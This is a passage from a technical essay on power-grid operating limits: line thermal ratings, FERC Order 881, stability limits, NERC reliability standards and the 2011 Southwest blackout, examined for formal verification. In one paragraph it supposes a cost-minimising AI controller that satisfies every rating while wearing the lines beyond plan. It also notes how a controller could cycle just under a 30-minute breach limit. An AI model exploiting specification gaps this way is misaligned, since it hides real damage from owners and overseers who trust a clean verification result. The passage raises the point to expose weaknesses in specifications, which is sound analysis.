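where $D$ is the conductor's diameter, $V$ the wind speed and $T_a$ the air temperature, while $\rho$, $\mu$ and $k$ are the density, viscosity and thermal conductivity of the air. The factor $K$ is 1 when the wind blows straight across the line and about 0.39 when it blows along it. In stronger winds, above about 1.3 m/s for a conductor the size of Drake, the expression in square brackets becomes $0.754\,(DV\rho/\mu)^{0.6}$.

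In *Standards Improve Line Ratings*, Douglass, who chaired the group that revised the standard in 2012, compares two ratings for a Drake conductor with a limit of 125°C. The table adds the other two combinations, using PJM's values for the conductor's surface and assuming full sun and a crosswind.

| Air temperature | Wind of 0.6 m/s | Wind of 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 1,270 A | 1,470 A |
| 40°C | 1,200 A | 1,390 A |

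In 40°C air with a 0.6 m/s wind, for example, the air removes 116 watts per metre and radiation removes 54, while the sun adds 25. The current can therefore supply 145 watts per metre, which gives a rating of about 1,200 A at a resistance of 0.000101 ohms per metre. Cooling the air by 10°C adds 70 A. Doubling the wind speed to 1.2 m/s, still a light wind, adds 190 A. Douglass puts the gap between the rating at 40°C and 1.2 m/s and the rating at 30°C and 0.6 m/s at 100 A. The gap here is 120 A because the exact figure depends on the assumed sunlight and conductor surface.

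### Types of rating

Ratings differ in how long they last and in how closely they follow the weather. A continuous or normal rating applies indefinitely, while an emergency rating applies for a limited time after something has failed. PJM's emergency ratings last up to 24 hours, although its operators try to get the flow back below the normal rating within four. It also has a 15-minute rating, which takes advantage of the time a conductor needs to heat up:

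$$m c \frac{dT_c}{dt} = I^2 R(T_c) + q_s - q_c - q_r$$

Here $mc$ is the heat needed to warm a metre of conductor by one degree. The result depends on how hot the line was when the failure happened, so a 15-minute rating always includes an assumption about the earlier flow. The advantage soon disappears. PJM says that all emergency ratings longer than 15 minutes are essentially the same, and that an owner can raise them only by accepting more risk.

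A static rating uses the same weather assumptions all year, and a seasonal rating changes the assumed air temperature a few times a year. An ambient-adjusted rating follows the actual or forecast air temperature but keeps a fixed assumption about wind. A dynamic rating also tracks conditions such as wind, sunshine or the measured sag of the line, and is recalculated at least every hour. Any of these can be a normal or an emergency rating.

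### Assumptions that owners choose

The standard's 2023 edition, for which IEEE is preparing a separate application guide, provides the equations but does not recommend weather conditions or conductor parameters to use in them. Engineers rely on conventions for these inputs. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, suggests a wind speed of 0.6 m/s where nobody has measured the wind along the line. PJM's guide assumes no wind for normal ratings and 1.5 knots (0.77 m/s) for emergency ratings. PJM's guide is voluntary, and owners may use other values if they have sound engineering reasons.

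The next table applies these conventions to a Drake conductor in full sun, with the air at 35°C.

| Maximum conductor temperature | No wind (PJM, normal) | 0.6 m/s (CIGRE) | 0.77 m/s (PJM, emergency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 790 A | 1,030 A | 1,090 A |
| 125°C | 1,000 A | 1,240 A | 1,300 A |
| 140°C | 1,110 A | 1,340 A | 1,400 A |

Two owners could therefore rate the same conductor in the same weather at 790 A and 1,030 A, even if they agreed on its maximum temperature. An owner that also accepted a maximum of 140°C, the temperature PJM used to compare its rating software with other programs, could justify 1,340 A.

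PJM's emergency rating allows the same maximum conductor temperature as its normal rating. At a limit of 100°C, the emergency rating is 300 A higher only because it assumes a light wind. In still air, a Drake line carrying 1,090 A will heat up to about 138°C.

PJM's engineers knew about this risk and accepted it. They originally assumed a wind of one knot, estimated that the real wind would be weaker 1% of the time, and calculated that one common conductor might then overheat by about 30°C. That would add two feet of sag, within the three-foot margin. But the guide now assumes 1.5 knots and still gives the risk as 1%. For the Drake conductor, the change raises the possible overheating from 24°C to 38°C. If sag increases in the same proportion, it would use up roughly the whole margin. Conductors with steel cores can also sag more at high temperatures than conventional calculations predict,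 by about two feet for a typical Drake line at 140°C. PJM is unsure how often this happens.

PJM's assumption about wind direction is less cautious than its assumption about wind speed. It assumes the wind blows straight across the line, which cools the line most. A wind of 0.77 m/s along the line would cool it no better than still air, so the emergency rating can be too high even when the wind is as strong as assumed.

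### Order 881 and dynamic ratings

In December 2021, FERC ordered transmission providers to stop relying on static ratings for short-term decisions. Providers must use ambient-adjusted ratings for every hour of the next ten days, and seasonal ratings, with at least four sets a year, for the period from ten days to a year ahead (Fernandez, 2025, *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request*). According to PJM's guide, the ambient-adjusted ratings must also come in steps of 5°F and extend 10°F beyond the hottest and coldest temperatures on record. These ratings fall in a heat wave and rise in cool weather, so the order can make a grid safer on the hottest days.

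The deadline was 12 July 2025. OATI, a software company, names six of its customers that met it: Avista, Bonneville Power Administration, Dominion Energy, Idaho Power, Santee Cooper and Southern Company. All six regional grid operators under FERC's jurisdiction obtained extensions. According to Utility Dive, PJM was the first of them to adopt the ratings fully, on 4 March 2026. The Southwest Power Pool planned to follow on 1 September, New England on 15 December and California on 17 December. New York and MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, have until the end of 2028. In a statement published with MISO's extension, a FERC commissioner cited an estimate that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost customers in MISO's region half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024.

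Software caused most of the delay. Lai (2025), in *Order 881 PJM Extension Request Informational Update*, reported that PJM's market and operations systems were not ready, and California's operator told FERC (2025) that it was still waiting for code from its vendors. PolicyRisk's *PacifiCorp Joins the 'Gimme More Time' Energy Parade* reports that PacifiCorp, a western utility, asked for a delay until October 2027 to avoid introducing barely tested ratings during two summer peaks. OATI (2026) announced that Entergy, three NextEra companies and several Florida providers were also calculating the new ratings with its software by August 2026.

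Ampacimon, which sells grid technology, told Utility Dive that ambient-adjusted ratings can raise capacity by 15% to 40% over static ratings. For a Drake conductor with a temperature limit of 100°C in a 0.6 m/s wind, a gain of 15% over the rating for 35°C air requires air at about 17°C. A gain of 40% requires air at about −20°C. At that temperature, few lines are likely to need the weather to cool them, but heating demand may be high.

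Dynamic ratings are still voluntary. After an inquiry in 2022, FERC issued *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* in June 2024 as an advance notice, the stage before a formal proposal. According to a FERC explainer, the agency asked whether and how ratings should reflect sunshine, how to use wind conditions to identify the lines that would benefit most, and what role sensors and forecasts should play. In March 2026 Utility Dive reported that FERC had accepted public comments but had not issued a final rule. Douglass favours dynamic ratings where engineers can measure the wind properly, but says their use is limited because they are volatile and hard to predict. An operator who schedules power stations a day ahead also has to know the rating a day ahead.

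### How often the weather is worse than assumed

PJM's guide reprints 26 station-years of hourly wind and air temperature records from Pittsburgh and Washington, collected between 1949 and 1964. The records show how often the wind was weaker than the 0.6 m/s that CIGRE suggests or the 0.77 m/s that PJM assumes for its emergency ratings.

| Period | Wind of one knot (0.5 m/s) or less | Wind above five knots (2.6 m/s) |
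|---|---|---|
| Summer days | 1.8% of hours | 80% |
| Summer nights | 4.8% | 63% |
| Winter days | 2.0% | 80% |
| Winter nights | 3.6% | 72% |

Most of the time a line could carry much more than its rating. With a five-knot crosswind in 35°C air, the Drake line with a limit of 100°C could carry about 1,490 A, against an emergency rating of 1,090 A. But on summer nights the wind was slower than the speed assumed in the rating for about one hour in 21. PJM's engineers looked for long spells of hot, still air, and the longest they found lasted three hours at more than 25°C, which is long enough to heat a conductor fully.

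The frequencies of the lightest winds are partly guesswork. Many of the instruments did not turn until the wind reached two or three knots, so the engineers divided the hours recorded as calm among zero, one and two knots. In all four periods the resulting shares are in a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 3 to 5, so they probably came from a formula rather than from measurements. The records also come from only two places, one of them an airport, where the wind may be stronger than in a sheltered line corridor. PJM's guide calls the data old and recommends replacing them with data that reflect climate change.

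Still air is more common at night, and PJM's night ratings leave out the heat of the sun. Leaving it out raises the Drake emergency rating at 35°C from 1,090 to 1,210 A, and the guide does not specify a lower wind speed at night to compensate. Douglass considers it incorrect to raise night ratings for cool air and the absence of sun when the wind in the corridor is low. CIGRE suggests assuming a weaker wind at night, possibly none.

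Ambient adjustment can also make the wind assumption more important. Under a fixed rating calculated for 35°C, cooler air partly compensates for a lack of wind. A Drake line carrying 1,090 A in a one-knot crosswind stays below 100°C if the air is cooler than about 23°C. An ambient-adjusted emergency rating would rise as the air cooled and remove that margin, so a one-knot crosswind would never keep a fully loaded line below 100°C.

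### What a proof about ratings would establish

A proof that no line exceeds its rating shows only that each current stays below the limit recorded in a database. The metal will stay below its maximum temperature only if the weather along every stretch of the line also cools it at least as well as the rating assumes. Keeping the line clear of the trees also requires that the trees and the ground are still as the last survey recorded them.

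PJM's emergency ratings bring a probability into the N-1 formula through $L$. PJM expected a line to operate under emergency conditions for about 350 hours in 35 years. If the wind is too weak for 1% of those hours, the line may overheat for about 3.5 hours. At the rate for summer nights, the figure is 17 hours. Either may be acceptable, but these estimates treat emergencies and still air as independent, and a hot, windless evening when everyone runs air conditioning could bring both. A formal specification could make the risk visible by limiting temperature instead of current:

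$$\Pr(T_c > T_{\max}) \le p$$

The world model would then need a description of the wind along each line, which is much harder to obtain than a single number.

The rating in the database can also be wrong. A line's rating should be that of its weakest part, which may be a switch or a short connecting wire in a substation. Certrec's *Mississippi Power Company (MPC) Noncompliant With FAC-009-1 R1 (Now FAC-008-5)* describes a line for which the company had recorded the main conductor as the weakest part, when the weakest part was a set of connecting wires called jumpers. Correcting the rating to 1,496 A lowered it by only 16 A. The company then inspected 106 of its 108 transmission substations on site to look for other errors. Calculations from the existing records could not have replaced these inspections.

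Operators can also change a rating while they are using it. When AEMO cannot keep flows within their limits by adjusting generation, its first option is to obtain a revised thermal rating from the line's owner, and its last is to shed load. A higher rating is reasonable in a strong wind, but a specification has to state who may raise the rating and on what evidence. Otherwise, an overloaded line could become compliant without any change in its current.

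A controller that obeys every rating could still invalidate the assumptions behind the ratings. PJM bases its estimates of lost strength on the fact that lines mostly carry less than their full rating, and that most reach their design temperature for at most a few hours a year. An AI system designed to minimise cost could do so by using the full rating whenever cheap power was available. The aluminium would then spend more hours at high temperature and could lose more strength than the owner had planned for, even though the verifier would find no violations.

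## Setting the limits: voltage and stability limits from offline studies

Thermal ratings apply to individual pieces of equipment, but other limits apply to the total power flowing through a corridor, a group of lines that carries power from one area to another. These limits can be lower than the total that the lines' thermal ratings would allow. They guard against voltage collapse and generators losing synchronism with the rest of the grid. Engineers mostly find them by simulating failures in advance, and the control room receives the results as numbers.

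### Collapse below the thermal rating

Suppose the two lines from A to B run at 132 kV, are about 240 km long and have a reactance of 96 ohms each. Stations at A hold the voltage there at 132 kV. Stations at B supply the reactive power that B's customers need, but cannot support the voltage any further. If the lines have no resistance and A sends $P$ megawatts, the voltage at B follows from

$$V^2 = \frac{E^2}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{E^4}{4} - X^2P^2}$$

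where $E$ is the voltage at A and $X$ is 48 ohms with both lines in service or 96 ohms with one. If $P$ exceeds $E^2/2X$, the number under the square root is negative and no voltage at B satisfies the equations. On a real grid, the voltage would collapse. With one line, this happens at 91 MW.

| Transfer from A | Voltage at B, both lines | Voltage at B after one line fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 99% | 94% |
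| 70 MW | 98% | 90% |
| 80 MW | 97% | 86% |
| 90 MW | 97% | 75% |
| 100 MW | 96% | No solution |

The preventive plan from the earlier example sends 100 MW, because the surviving line could carry that much indefinitely. The same plan would black out B if one of these longer lines failed. The control room would have little warning, because before the failure each line carries half its rating and the voltage at B is only 4% low. The $5,600 corrective plan sends 130 MW, and the voltage would probably collapse long before B's stations had raised their output.

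A minimum-voltage rule would often stop the transfer earlier, at 71 MW if the minimum after a failure were 90%. But equipment that supports the voltage can keep it near normal until shortly before a collapse, so engineers also look for the collapse point.

Loss of synchronism is a matter of timing. A simple model of a generator at A is

$$M\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} = P_m - P_{\max}\sin\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the angle by which its rotor leads the rest of the grid, $M$ represents the rotor's inertia, $P_m$ is the power from the turbine and $P_{\max}$ is the most the lines can transmit. A nearby fault cuts $P_{\max}$ almost to zero, but the turbine keeps pushing and the rotor speeds up. When breakers disconnect the faulty line, $P_{\max}$ recovers to a lower value than before. If the rotor has advanced too far by then, the lines cannot slow it enough and it pulls out of step, even though a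 stable angle exists for the new network. The safe transfer therefore depends on how many hundredths of a second the breakers take.

### From simulations to a number

A typical study goes through five steps:

1. Engineers choose starting cases, which differ in demand, in which power stations run and in which lines are out for maintenance.
2. In each case they raise the transfer step by step, with more generation at the sending end and less at the receiving end.
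3. At every step they simulate the contingencies and check that voltages recover, generators stay synchronized and oscillations die away.
4. They note the highest transfer that passes before the first failure, then take the lowest of these figures across all cases and contingencies.
5. They subtract a margin and give the control room one number, or a table with a number for each arrangement of the grid.

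For arrangement $k$, the limit is

$$\ell_k = (1-m)\min_{s \in S_k,\ c \in C} x^*(s,c)$$

where $S_k$ is the finite set of cases studied, $x^*(s,c)$ is the highest transfer that passes and $m$ is the margin. With a margin of 5%, the limit for the two lines is 86 MW. That raises the hourly cost of the preventive plan from $6,800 to about $7,360, and the margin accounts for about $180 of the increase.

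If B had a capacitor bank that supplied 20 megavars of reactive power at full voltage, the collapse point would rise to 102 MW and the limit to 97 MW. The operator would then need a table with two limits and would have to know whether the bank was connected. Operating at the 97 MW limit while the bank was out for repair would put the transfer 6 MW above the collapse point without the bank, and nobody would notice until a line failed.

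Nobody prescribes the 5% margin. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 of the 17 reliability coordinators, the bodies that each oversee a region of the North American grid. Some use a percentage of the limit as their margin, some base it on an amount of load shedding, and others use none. The margin covers differences between the study and the real grid, but it also gives operators time to react before the flow reaches the true limit. Any part of it already used up as reaction time is no longer available to cover an error in the model.

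Someone who receives a limit may not be able to tell how large its margin is. NERC's standard on setting these limits, FAC-011-4, requires each coordinator's method to specify any margins. But NERC's *Establish and Communicate System Operating Limits*, or FAC-014-3, does not require coordinators to send out the margin with each stability limit. The required details are the limit's value, the type of instability, the critical equipment and contingencies, and the grid conditions it assumes. Limits are also published without their margins. FERC and NERC's (2012) report on the 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California gives limits of 2,200 MW and 1,800 MW for the two main routes into the affected area, with no margin for either.

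### SOLs and IROLs

North American rules call all of these system operating limits, or SOLs, a term that also includes every thermal rating and voltage limit. An interconnection reliability operating limit, or IROL, is an SOL whose breach could harm the wider system through instability, cascading or an uncontrolled break-up of the grid. Transmission operators set the SOLs for their own networks. Reliability coordinators write the method for setting SOLs, and they set the IROLs and any stability limit that affects more than one operator. If neighbours arrive at different values, NERC favours the more conservative one in its draft rationale for the standard.

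Since April 2024, FAC-011-4 has required a minimum list of contingencies, with much the same single failures as the planners' P1 category. Operators must assume the worse of a single-phase and a three-phase fault, and that protection works normally. Coordinators decide whether to add others, such as stuck breakers or double circuits. Flows and voltages must stay within emergency limits after a required contingency, but after an added one the system only has to avoid instability, cascading and uncontrolled separation. Operators also may not count on automatic low-frequency or low-voltage load shedding when they calculate a stability limit.

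The optional part of the list causes disputes. NERC describes a coordinator that set an IROL because a stuck breaker in a neighbour's grid would endanger its own grid. The coordinator asked the neighbour for help, but the neighbour does not study stuck breakers, and the discussions failed.

Under FAC-011-4, each coordinator also sets its own criteria for an IROL. The 16 coordinators had about 99 IROLs in total; one coordinator had 44 and five had none. Those five count a limit as an IROL only if it affects other operators or coordinators. One coordinator classifies every stability limit as an IROL, while most treat the stability limits of individual generators as ordinary SOLs. About half of the coordinators use a threshold for lost load, ranging from 1,000 to 2,400 MW.

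Some of this variety may be deliberate. Almost all the coordinators told NERC that the standards discourage them from setting IROLs, because even one brings extra duties, including physical security, cyber security and vegetation clearing. Several use substitutes such as "SOL Plus", a limit that one coordinator treats like an IROL without calling it one. NERC's reviewers suspected that such labels help coordinators avoid the extra duties. A program that used the official list of IROLs would miss these substitute limits.

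### Thirty minutes

Each IROL has a maximum breach time, $T_v$, of at most 30 minutes. Coordinators must prepare plans to prevent a breach or end it within that time, by load shedding if necessary. Operators check the grid against its limits in a study for the next day and again at least every 30 minutes in real time. The time limit in the operating standard amounts to

$$\text{for every } t \text{ there is a } t' \in [t,\ t+T_v]: \quad x(t') \le \text{IROL}$$

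where $x(t)$ is the transfer. The rule restricts only continuous breaches, so a controller could exceed the limit for 29 minutes, dip below it for one and start again. Coordinators' separate duty to prevent breaches should rule this out, but a formal specification would have to include that duty too.

One coordinator asked NERC's reviewers why it should disconnect customers in midwinter to meet a 30-minute deadline when generators already adjusting their output would end the breach in 35 minutes. Applied literally, the rule requires the disconnection. The reviewers recommended more flexible criteria for emergencies with no pre-established IROL, such as after a storm has knocked out five lines.

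In those emergencies, coordinators even differ on when the 30 minutes begin. One allows 15 minutes to study whether the next failure would cause cascading, and counts them towards the 30. Another starts counting only after its studies have confirmed the danger, so the same grid could remain exposed for longer without exceeding the deadline.

### The blackout of 8 September 2011

On a hot afternoon, a 500 kV line in Arizona, from Hassayampa to North Gila, disconnected, and within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico lost power. The line had disconnected several times before, most recently that July, without causing cascading outages.

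The line was part of the main route from Arizona to San Diego. Its power shifted to Path 44, a group of five 230 kV lines from the Los Angeles area, and to the Imperial Irrigation District's lower-voltage network, which lies between Arizona and San Diego. Two of the district's transformers overloaded. Their relays were set to disconnect them at 127% of their normal rating, so close to the emergency rating of 110% that operators had too little time to respond. As more equipment disconnected, an automatic scheme shut down generation that San Diego needed, although the transformer the scheme was meant to protect was at 38% of its normal rating. The load on Path 44 then rose so high that another scheme cut San Diego off from the north, and the whole area lost power.

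The studies had largely missed the route through the Imperial Irrigation District. The district's 92 kV network was below the 100 kV threshold where the reliability rules generally began to apply, so neither the region's coordinator nor the affected operators treated it as part of the bulk grid. When the line was lost, 168 MW of its flow, about 12%, moved onto this network. A draft study in January 2011 had suggested that failures on the bigger lines could affect the district's transformers, but the district did not reconsider how it studied them.

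Before the failure, both main routes were well within their limits.

| Route | Flow | Limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassayampa to North Gila | 1,372 MW | 1,800 MW | 76% |
| Path 44 | 1,302 MW | 2,200 MW | 59% |

FERC and NERC concluded that both limits were invalid, partly because nobody had properly studied how the automatic protection schemes would interact. The limit on the Arizona line would have had to be at least 24% lower to rule out that afternoon's flow. A margin of a few percent can cover small errors in a study, but it can't make up for a network left out of it.

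The region's coordinator recognised no IROLs. Western operators believed they would not need any as long as they stayed within conditions they had studied. FERC and NERC concluded from the cascade that an IROL had been violated. They also found that its $T_v$ should have been essentially zero, making even a brief breach unacceptable, because cascading began within seconds of the line's loss.

Under this finding, an IROL is a dangerous condition that can exist even if no one has identified it. NERC's *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), a voluntary guideline, instead describes IROLs as "fundamentally limits rather than conditions". The choice matters for a formal specification. On 8 September, the statement "no flow exceeds an IROL" was true because the list of IROLs was empty, even though the statement "no single failure will cause cascading" was false.

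### Testing the grid as it is now

Online stability assessment partly closes this gap. A program takes the latest measurements, simulates the contingencies from that state and recalculates the limits, instead of comparing a flow with a number from an old study. FAC-011-4 permits both approaches. According to NERC, several coordinators monitor voltage stability with programs that typically run every 5 to 10 minutes, and several also simulate in real time whether generators would stay synchronized. Others still compare flows with fixed limits from spreadsheets or written guides.

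Coordinators told NERC that they wanted better tools. The existing ones need a lot of manual input, often take too long and produce limits that are hard to validate. Online models also tend to be simpler than planners' models, and neighbouring coordinators can get different results for the same contingency.

Fresh measurements correct an outdated starting state but not errors in the model. In 2011, the western coordinator's real-time model gave the Imperial Irrigation District's transformers half the impedance they had in the planning model, which changed their calculated loading by about 16%. Another operator lost its real-time contingency analysis more than half an hour before that year's blackout and told neither the coordinator nor its neighbours. A controller that depends on online assessment needs a rule for when the assessment stops, such as reverting to a cautious fixed limit.

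### What a proof about a simulated limit would establish

A verifier can easily prove that a controller never sends more than $\ell_k$ through a corridor. For that to mean the grid is secure, a further statement has to hold for every arrangement $k$:

$$\text{for every } s, u \text{ with } x(s,u) \le \ell_k \text{ and every } c \in C: \quad F(s,u,c) \in L$$

The offline study tests this in a finite number of cases, which is the kind of evidence that Dalrymple wanted proofs to replace. Engineers assume that the untested cases in between behave similarly and that a smaller transfer is always safer, but either assumption can be false. On the day of the blackout, power stations in the San Diego and Baja California areas were producing 1,606 MW less than their summer peak, which made the lost line's power harder to replace. A single limit on the flow from Arizona does not change with local generation.

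The two lines from A to B don't need a simulation, because the formula $P \le E^2/2X$ proves that a voltage solution exists for every transfer up to 91 MW. The 5% margin only has to cover errors in the data and the model. On a large grid with no such formula, the margin also has to cover the cases that nobody simulated, so a verifier that takes $\ell_k$ as an input relies on the engineers' judgment that the margin is big enough.

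A specification could at least make each limit valid only under the conditions assumed in its study. FAC-014-3 already requires coordinators to describe the grid conditions and critical equipment for every stability limit and IROL. If they wrote these descriptions as conditions that a program could check, a controller could stop using a limit whenever the grid no longer matched the study. This check would detect a disconnected capacitor bank, but it would have missed the transformers in 2011 because the studies left them out, so they could not have been listed as critical.

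## Turning undefined terms in the standards into checkable conditions

NERC's planning standard for North America, TPL-001-5.1, does not specify some of the limits that make up $L$. It requires acceptable damping, acceptable voltages and no cascading, but leaves planners to decide what those terms mean. Europe's "acceptable consequences" and Australia's "reasonably possible" also leave room for interpretation. The table lists the main undefined terms in NERC's standard.

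| Clause | What NERC requires | What a program would still need |
|---|---|---|
| R4.1.3 | "acceptable damping as established by" the planners | A minimum rate at which oscillations die away |
| R5 | Criteria for steady voltages, voltage changes after a contingency, and recovery after a fault | The numbers, including at least one low voltage level and a maximum time below it |
| R6 | A documented method for identifying instability | Tests for cascading, voltage instability and uncontrolled islanding |
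| R3.4 | A study of events "expected to produce more severe System impacts" | A measure of severity, and grounds for trusting the expectation |
| Glossary | No cascading "beyond an area predetermined by studies" | The area, or the studies that determine it |

The clauses on damping, voltage and instability at least specify who must supply the missing value, so a programmer can make it a parameter in the formula and ask the planner to set it.

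R3.4 is harder, because an expectation is a fact about the planner and not about the grid. To rely on the shorter list $C_{\text{sel}}$, a verifier would need a proof that

$$\text{if } F(s,u,c') \in L \text{ for every } c' \in C_{\text{sel}}, \text{ then } F(s,u,c) \in L \text{ for every } c \in C$$

The planner's written rationale may make this plausible, but it is rarely going to be a proof.

Some of the stability requirements are specific enough that a program could check them from the output of a simulation. After a P1 event, no generator may lose synchronism. After a P2 to P7 event, a generator may lose synchronism, provided the resulting swings disconnect only that generator and the equipment directly connected to it.

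### Damping as a minimum ratio

After a fault, generators in one area can swing against those in another, so that power surges back and forth along the lines between them. If the peaks of the swing shrink from $X_0$ to $X_n$ over $n$ cycles, the damping ratio is approximately

$$\zeta \approx \frac{1}{2\pi n}\ln\frac{X_0}{X_n}$$

At a ratio of zero the swing never dies away, and at a negative ratio it grows.

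ERCOT's *Transmission Planning Criteria* (2025), which apply to most of the Texas grid, require a damping ratio of at least 3% for oscillations between 0.2 and 2 cycles a second. WECC's *Transmission System Planning Performance*, a set of default criteria from the reliability body for western North America, classifies an oscillation as unstable only if it does not show positive damping within 30 seconds.

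Suppose the loss of a line starts a 100 MW swing at 0.5 cycles a second with a damping ratio of 1%. The swing passes WECC's test because it is shrinking, but it fails ERCOT's because it shrinks too slowly. After 30 seconds it is still 39 MW, compared with 6 MW at ERCOT's minimum damping ratio. A swing at 3 cycles a second that never died away would fail WECC's test but fall outside the frequency range of ERCOT's. ERCOT's general requirement for a stable grid might still apply, but it has no numerical threshold.

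A minimum damping ratio also needs a rule for measuring it. In its 2025 method for setting operating limits, CAISO, the reliability coordinator for part of the western grid, recommends measuring towards the end of a simulation, after automatic schemes have acted. In a ten-second run, that means starting about two seconds after the fault clears. CAISO's worked example measures a ratio of 4.9% over five cycles, but a swing at 0.2 cycles a second completes fewer than two in the remaining eight seconds. CAISO requires longer runs if swings have not died away, but a program would need a minimum number of cycles. It would also need a list of places to measure, which CAISO leaves to engineering judgment.

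### Voltage recovery as a level and a time

Voltage can stay low long after breakers have disconnected a fault, mainly because air-conditioner motors have stalled and are drawing heavy current. NERC's *Whitepaper on Transient Voltage Response Criteria* (2022) describes a fault in Southern California in August 1997. The voltage at one substation took 25 seconds to return to normal, and about 3,500 MW of load disconnected.

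WECC and ERCOT both express acceptable recovery as a voltage and a deadline, as R5 requires, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | WECC default | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after P1 | 80% within 20 seconds | 90% within 5 seconds |
| Recovery after P2 to P7 | 80% within 20 seconds | 90% within 10 seconds |
| Percentage of what | The voltage before the contingency | The nominal voltage |
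| Start of the clock | The initiating event | The moment the fault clears |
| Later dips, after a single-phase fault | At most half a second below 70%, and two seconds below 80% | No separate limit |
| Where it applies | Busbars that supply customers | All transmission busbars above 100 kV |

Neither WECC's nor ERCOT's voltage criteria are stricter in every case, so a controller that had to satisfy both would need both sets of conditions. Two examples show this for a busbar that supplies customers and was at its nominal voltage before the fault. In the first, a P1 fault occurs and the voltage returns to 85% at once but needs 12 seconds to reach 90%. The grid passes under WECC's criteria and fails under ERCOT's. In the second, a breaker sticks during a single-phase fault. The voltage recovers to 85% within a second, sags to 75% for three seconds, and settles above 90% after eight seconds.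 The grid passes under ERCOT's criteria and fails under WECC's.

ERCOT's phrase "shall recover to 0.90 p.u. within five seconds" also has two readings. If $t$ is the number of seconds since the fault cleared, they are

$$\text{there is a } t \le 5 \text{ with } V(t) \ge 0.90 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 5: \ V(t) \ge 0.90$$

A voltage that reaches 90% after four seconds and falls back to 70% after six meets a requirement to reach 90%, but not a requirement to stay there. Most engineers would presumably want the stricter requirement. WECC explicitly limits later dips, but those limits do not cover three-phase faults, which planners must simulate for most P1 events.

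Even "nominal" does not have a fixed value. WECC limits steady voltage after a contingency to 110% of nominal but lets each planner choose the nominal value, which defaults to 525 kV for the 500 kV grid. A reading of 555 kV is within the limit at 106% if the planner keeps the default, but violates it at 111% if the planner chooses 500 kV.

Other planners' criteria vary even more. Among the examples NERC collected, one allows the voltage to stay below 80% for at most a quarter of a second, while WECC allows 20 seconds.

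### Cascading as a stopping rule

NERC's definition of cascading has long been disputed. In a rule published in January 2008, FERC rejected a proposed variant that dropped the words "by studies", because without them a company could have decided in advance that an outage might spread to the edge of its territory without counting as a cascade. FERC had suggested a stricter reading that counted any loss beyond what the relays would disconnect in response to the original fault as cascading. NERC and several utilities objected that even an outage contained exactly as planned could then count. MidAmerican, a utility, asked for a definition based on lost load, with 1,000 MW as an example. FERC adopted neither idea and suggested that NERC write criteria for how far an outage may spread. Planners still choose their own criteria under R6.

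CAISO has turned the definition into a procedure. Like the European simulation of evolving contingencies, it disconnects overloaded equipment round by round, but it leaves out manual remedial actions. In symbols,

$$D_0 = c, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, i : |f_i(D_k)| > \tau_i \,\}$$

where $D_k$ is the equipment out of service after $k$ rounds, $f_i(D_k)$ is the resulting flow on element $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the flow at which that element is assumed to disconnect. CAISO sets $\tau_i$ at the element's trip setting or 125% of its highest emergency rating, whichever is lower. If the disconnections stop, the studies have determined the affected area and CAISO concludes that there is no cascading. If the power flow calculation diverges, there is, although engineers may investigate further "if time allows". A grid has finitely many elements, so the procedure always ends, which makes it a usable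 test for a machine.

The result depends heavily on $\tau_i$. WECC also uses 125%, but of the highest seasonal rating, and only where the planner doesn't know the trip setting. PSCo's *Public Service Company Supporting Documents* (2022), from a Colorado utility, call for an investigation when an overload exceeds what the element's relay will tolerate. In the triangle of substations, suppose A sends 320 MW to the city, each line's highest rating of any kind is 250 MW, and the relays tolerate 150% of that rating. If the direct line fails, the other two carry 128% of their rating. A planner using WECC's default would flag a possible cascade, but one using PSCo's overload test would not, because the relays would not trip the lines below 375 MW.

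The result depends just as much on how the end point is defined. With CAISO's 125% threshold and no lower trip setting, the procedure disconnects both remaining lines and the city loses all power. This counts as cascading if the software keeps the city's load in the model, because the calculation then fails. If the software treats the city's substation as switched off, the rest of the grid solves normally and there is no cascading. ERCOT's *DWG Procedure Manual* (2025) would count the event as cascading either way, since its definition covers any uncontrolled loss of equipment through overload. The manual gives no minimum size, although ERCOT's *System Operating Limit Methodology* (2014) has a separate section of guidelines on load-loss thresholds.

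The choice matters most to planners for extreme events, because planners have to consider remedies for those only if a study shows cascading. In a P1 event, the overloaded lines would already violate the ordinary rating limits.

Divergence is an awkward criterion for a proof. A calculation can diverge because the equations have no solution or because the solver started from a poor guess. A verifier would need to distinguish the two, and proving that no solution exists is much harder than observing that a solver failed to converge.

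The trip settings must also be correct. For the Imperial Irrigation District's transformers in the 2011 blackout, CAISO's default threshold would be 137.5% of the normal rating, but the transformers' relays were set at 127%. A program using that default would have kept the transformers in service at loadings that actually tripped them.

### Why NERC leaves the numbers to planners

NERC argues that voltage criteria must be specific to each grid. Each criterion is a proxy for many risks that planners once could not simulate directly, and those risks differ from place to place. A nuclear power station may disconnect if the voltage at its pumps stays low. Converters on long DC lines can fail when the voltage dips by about 20%. Where nothing this sensitive is nearby, a slow voltage recovery may be harmless, and a strict recovery deadline would make customers pay for equipment that prevents no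 outage.

A uniform numerical limit can also become stricter without anyone changing it. Older simulations used simple demand models that left out stalled motors, so simulated voltages recovered quickly. Newer models include stalled motors and show slower recovery on the same grid. NERC warns that some existing criteria may have become too strict by accident as a result.

The same number can be too lax elsewhere. Many line relays infer a fault from low voltage combined with high current. NERC calculates that a relay set to tolerate 150% of a line's four-hour emergency rating at 85% voltage would tolerate only 88% of that rating at 50% voltage. Such relays can act within about 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, so a heavily loaded line could disconnect long before WECC's 20 seconds were up, even if the voltage then recovered on time. NERC recommends simulating the relays on such lines instead of relying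 on the voltage criterion alone.

This is a good argument against setting one number for the whole continent, but a weaker one for leaving the criteria undefined, because NERC could require planners to derive their numbers from the relays, motors and power stations on their own grids.

### What counts as a violation

NERC grades violations of each requirement from lower to severe. For R5, the only violation it defines is having no criteria, and for R6 it is failing to define and document them. Both are severe. A planner whose criterion allowed the voltage to stay below 10% for an hour would still have specified a level and a time, as R5 requires. An auditor might well object, but the NERC table lists no violation for a criterion that is too weak. For R3.4, failing to identify the more severe events at all is a violation of the lowest grade.

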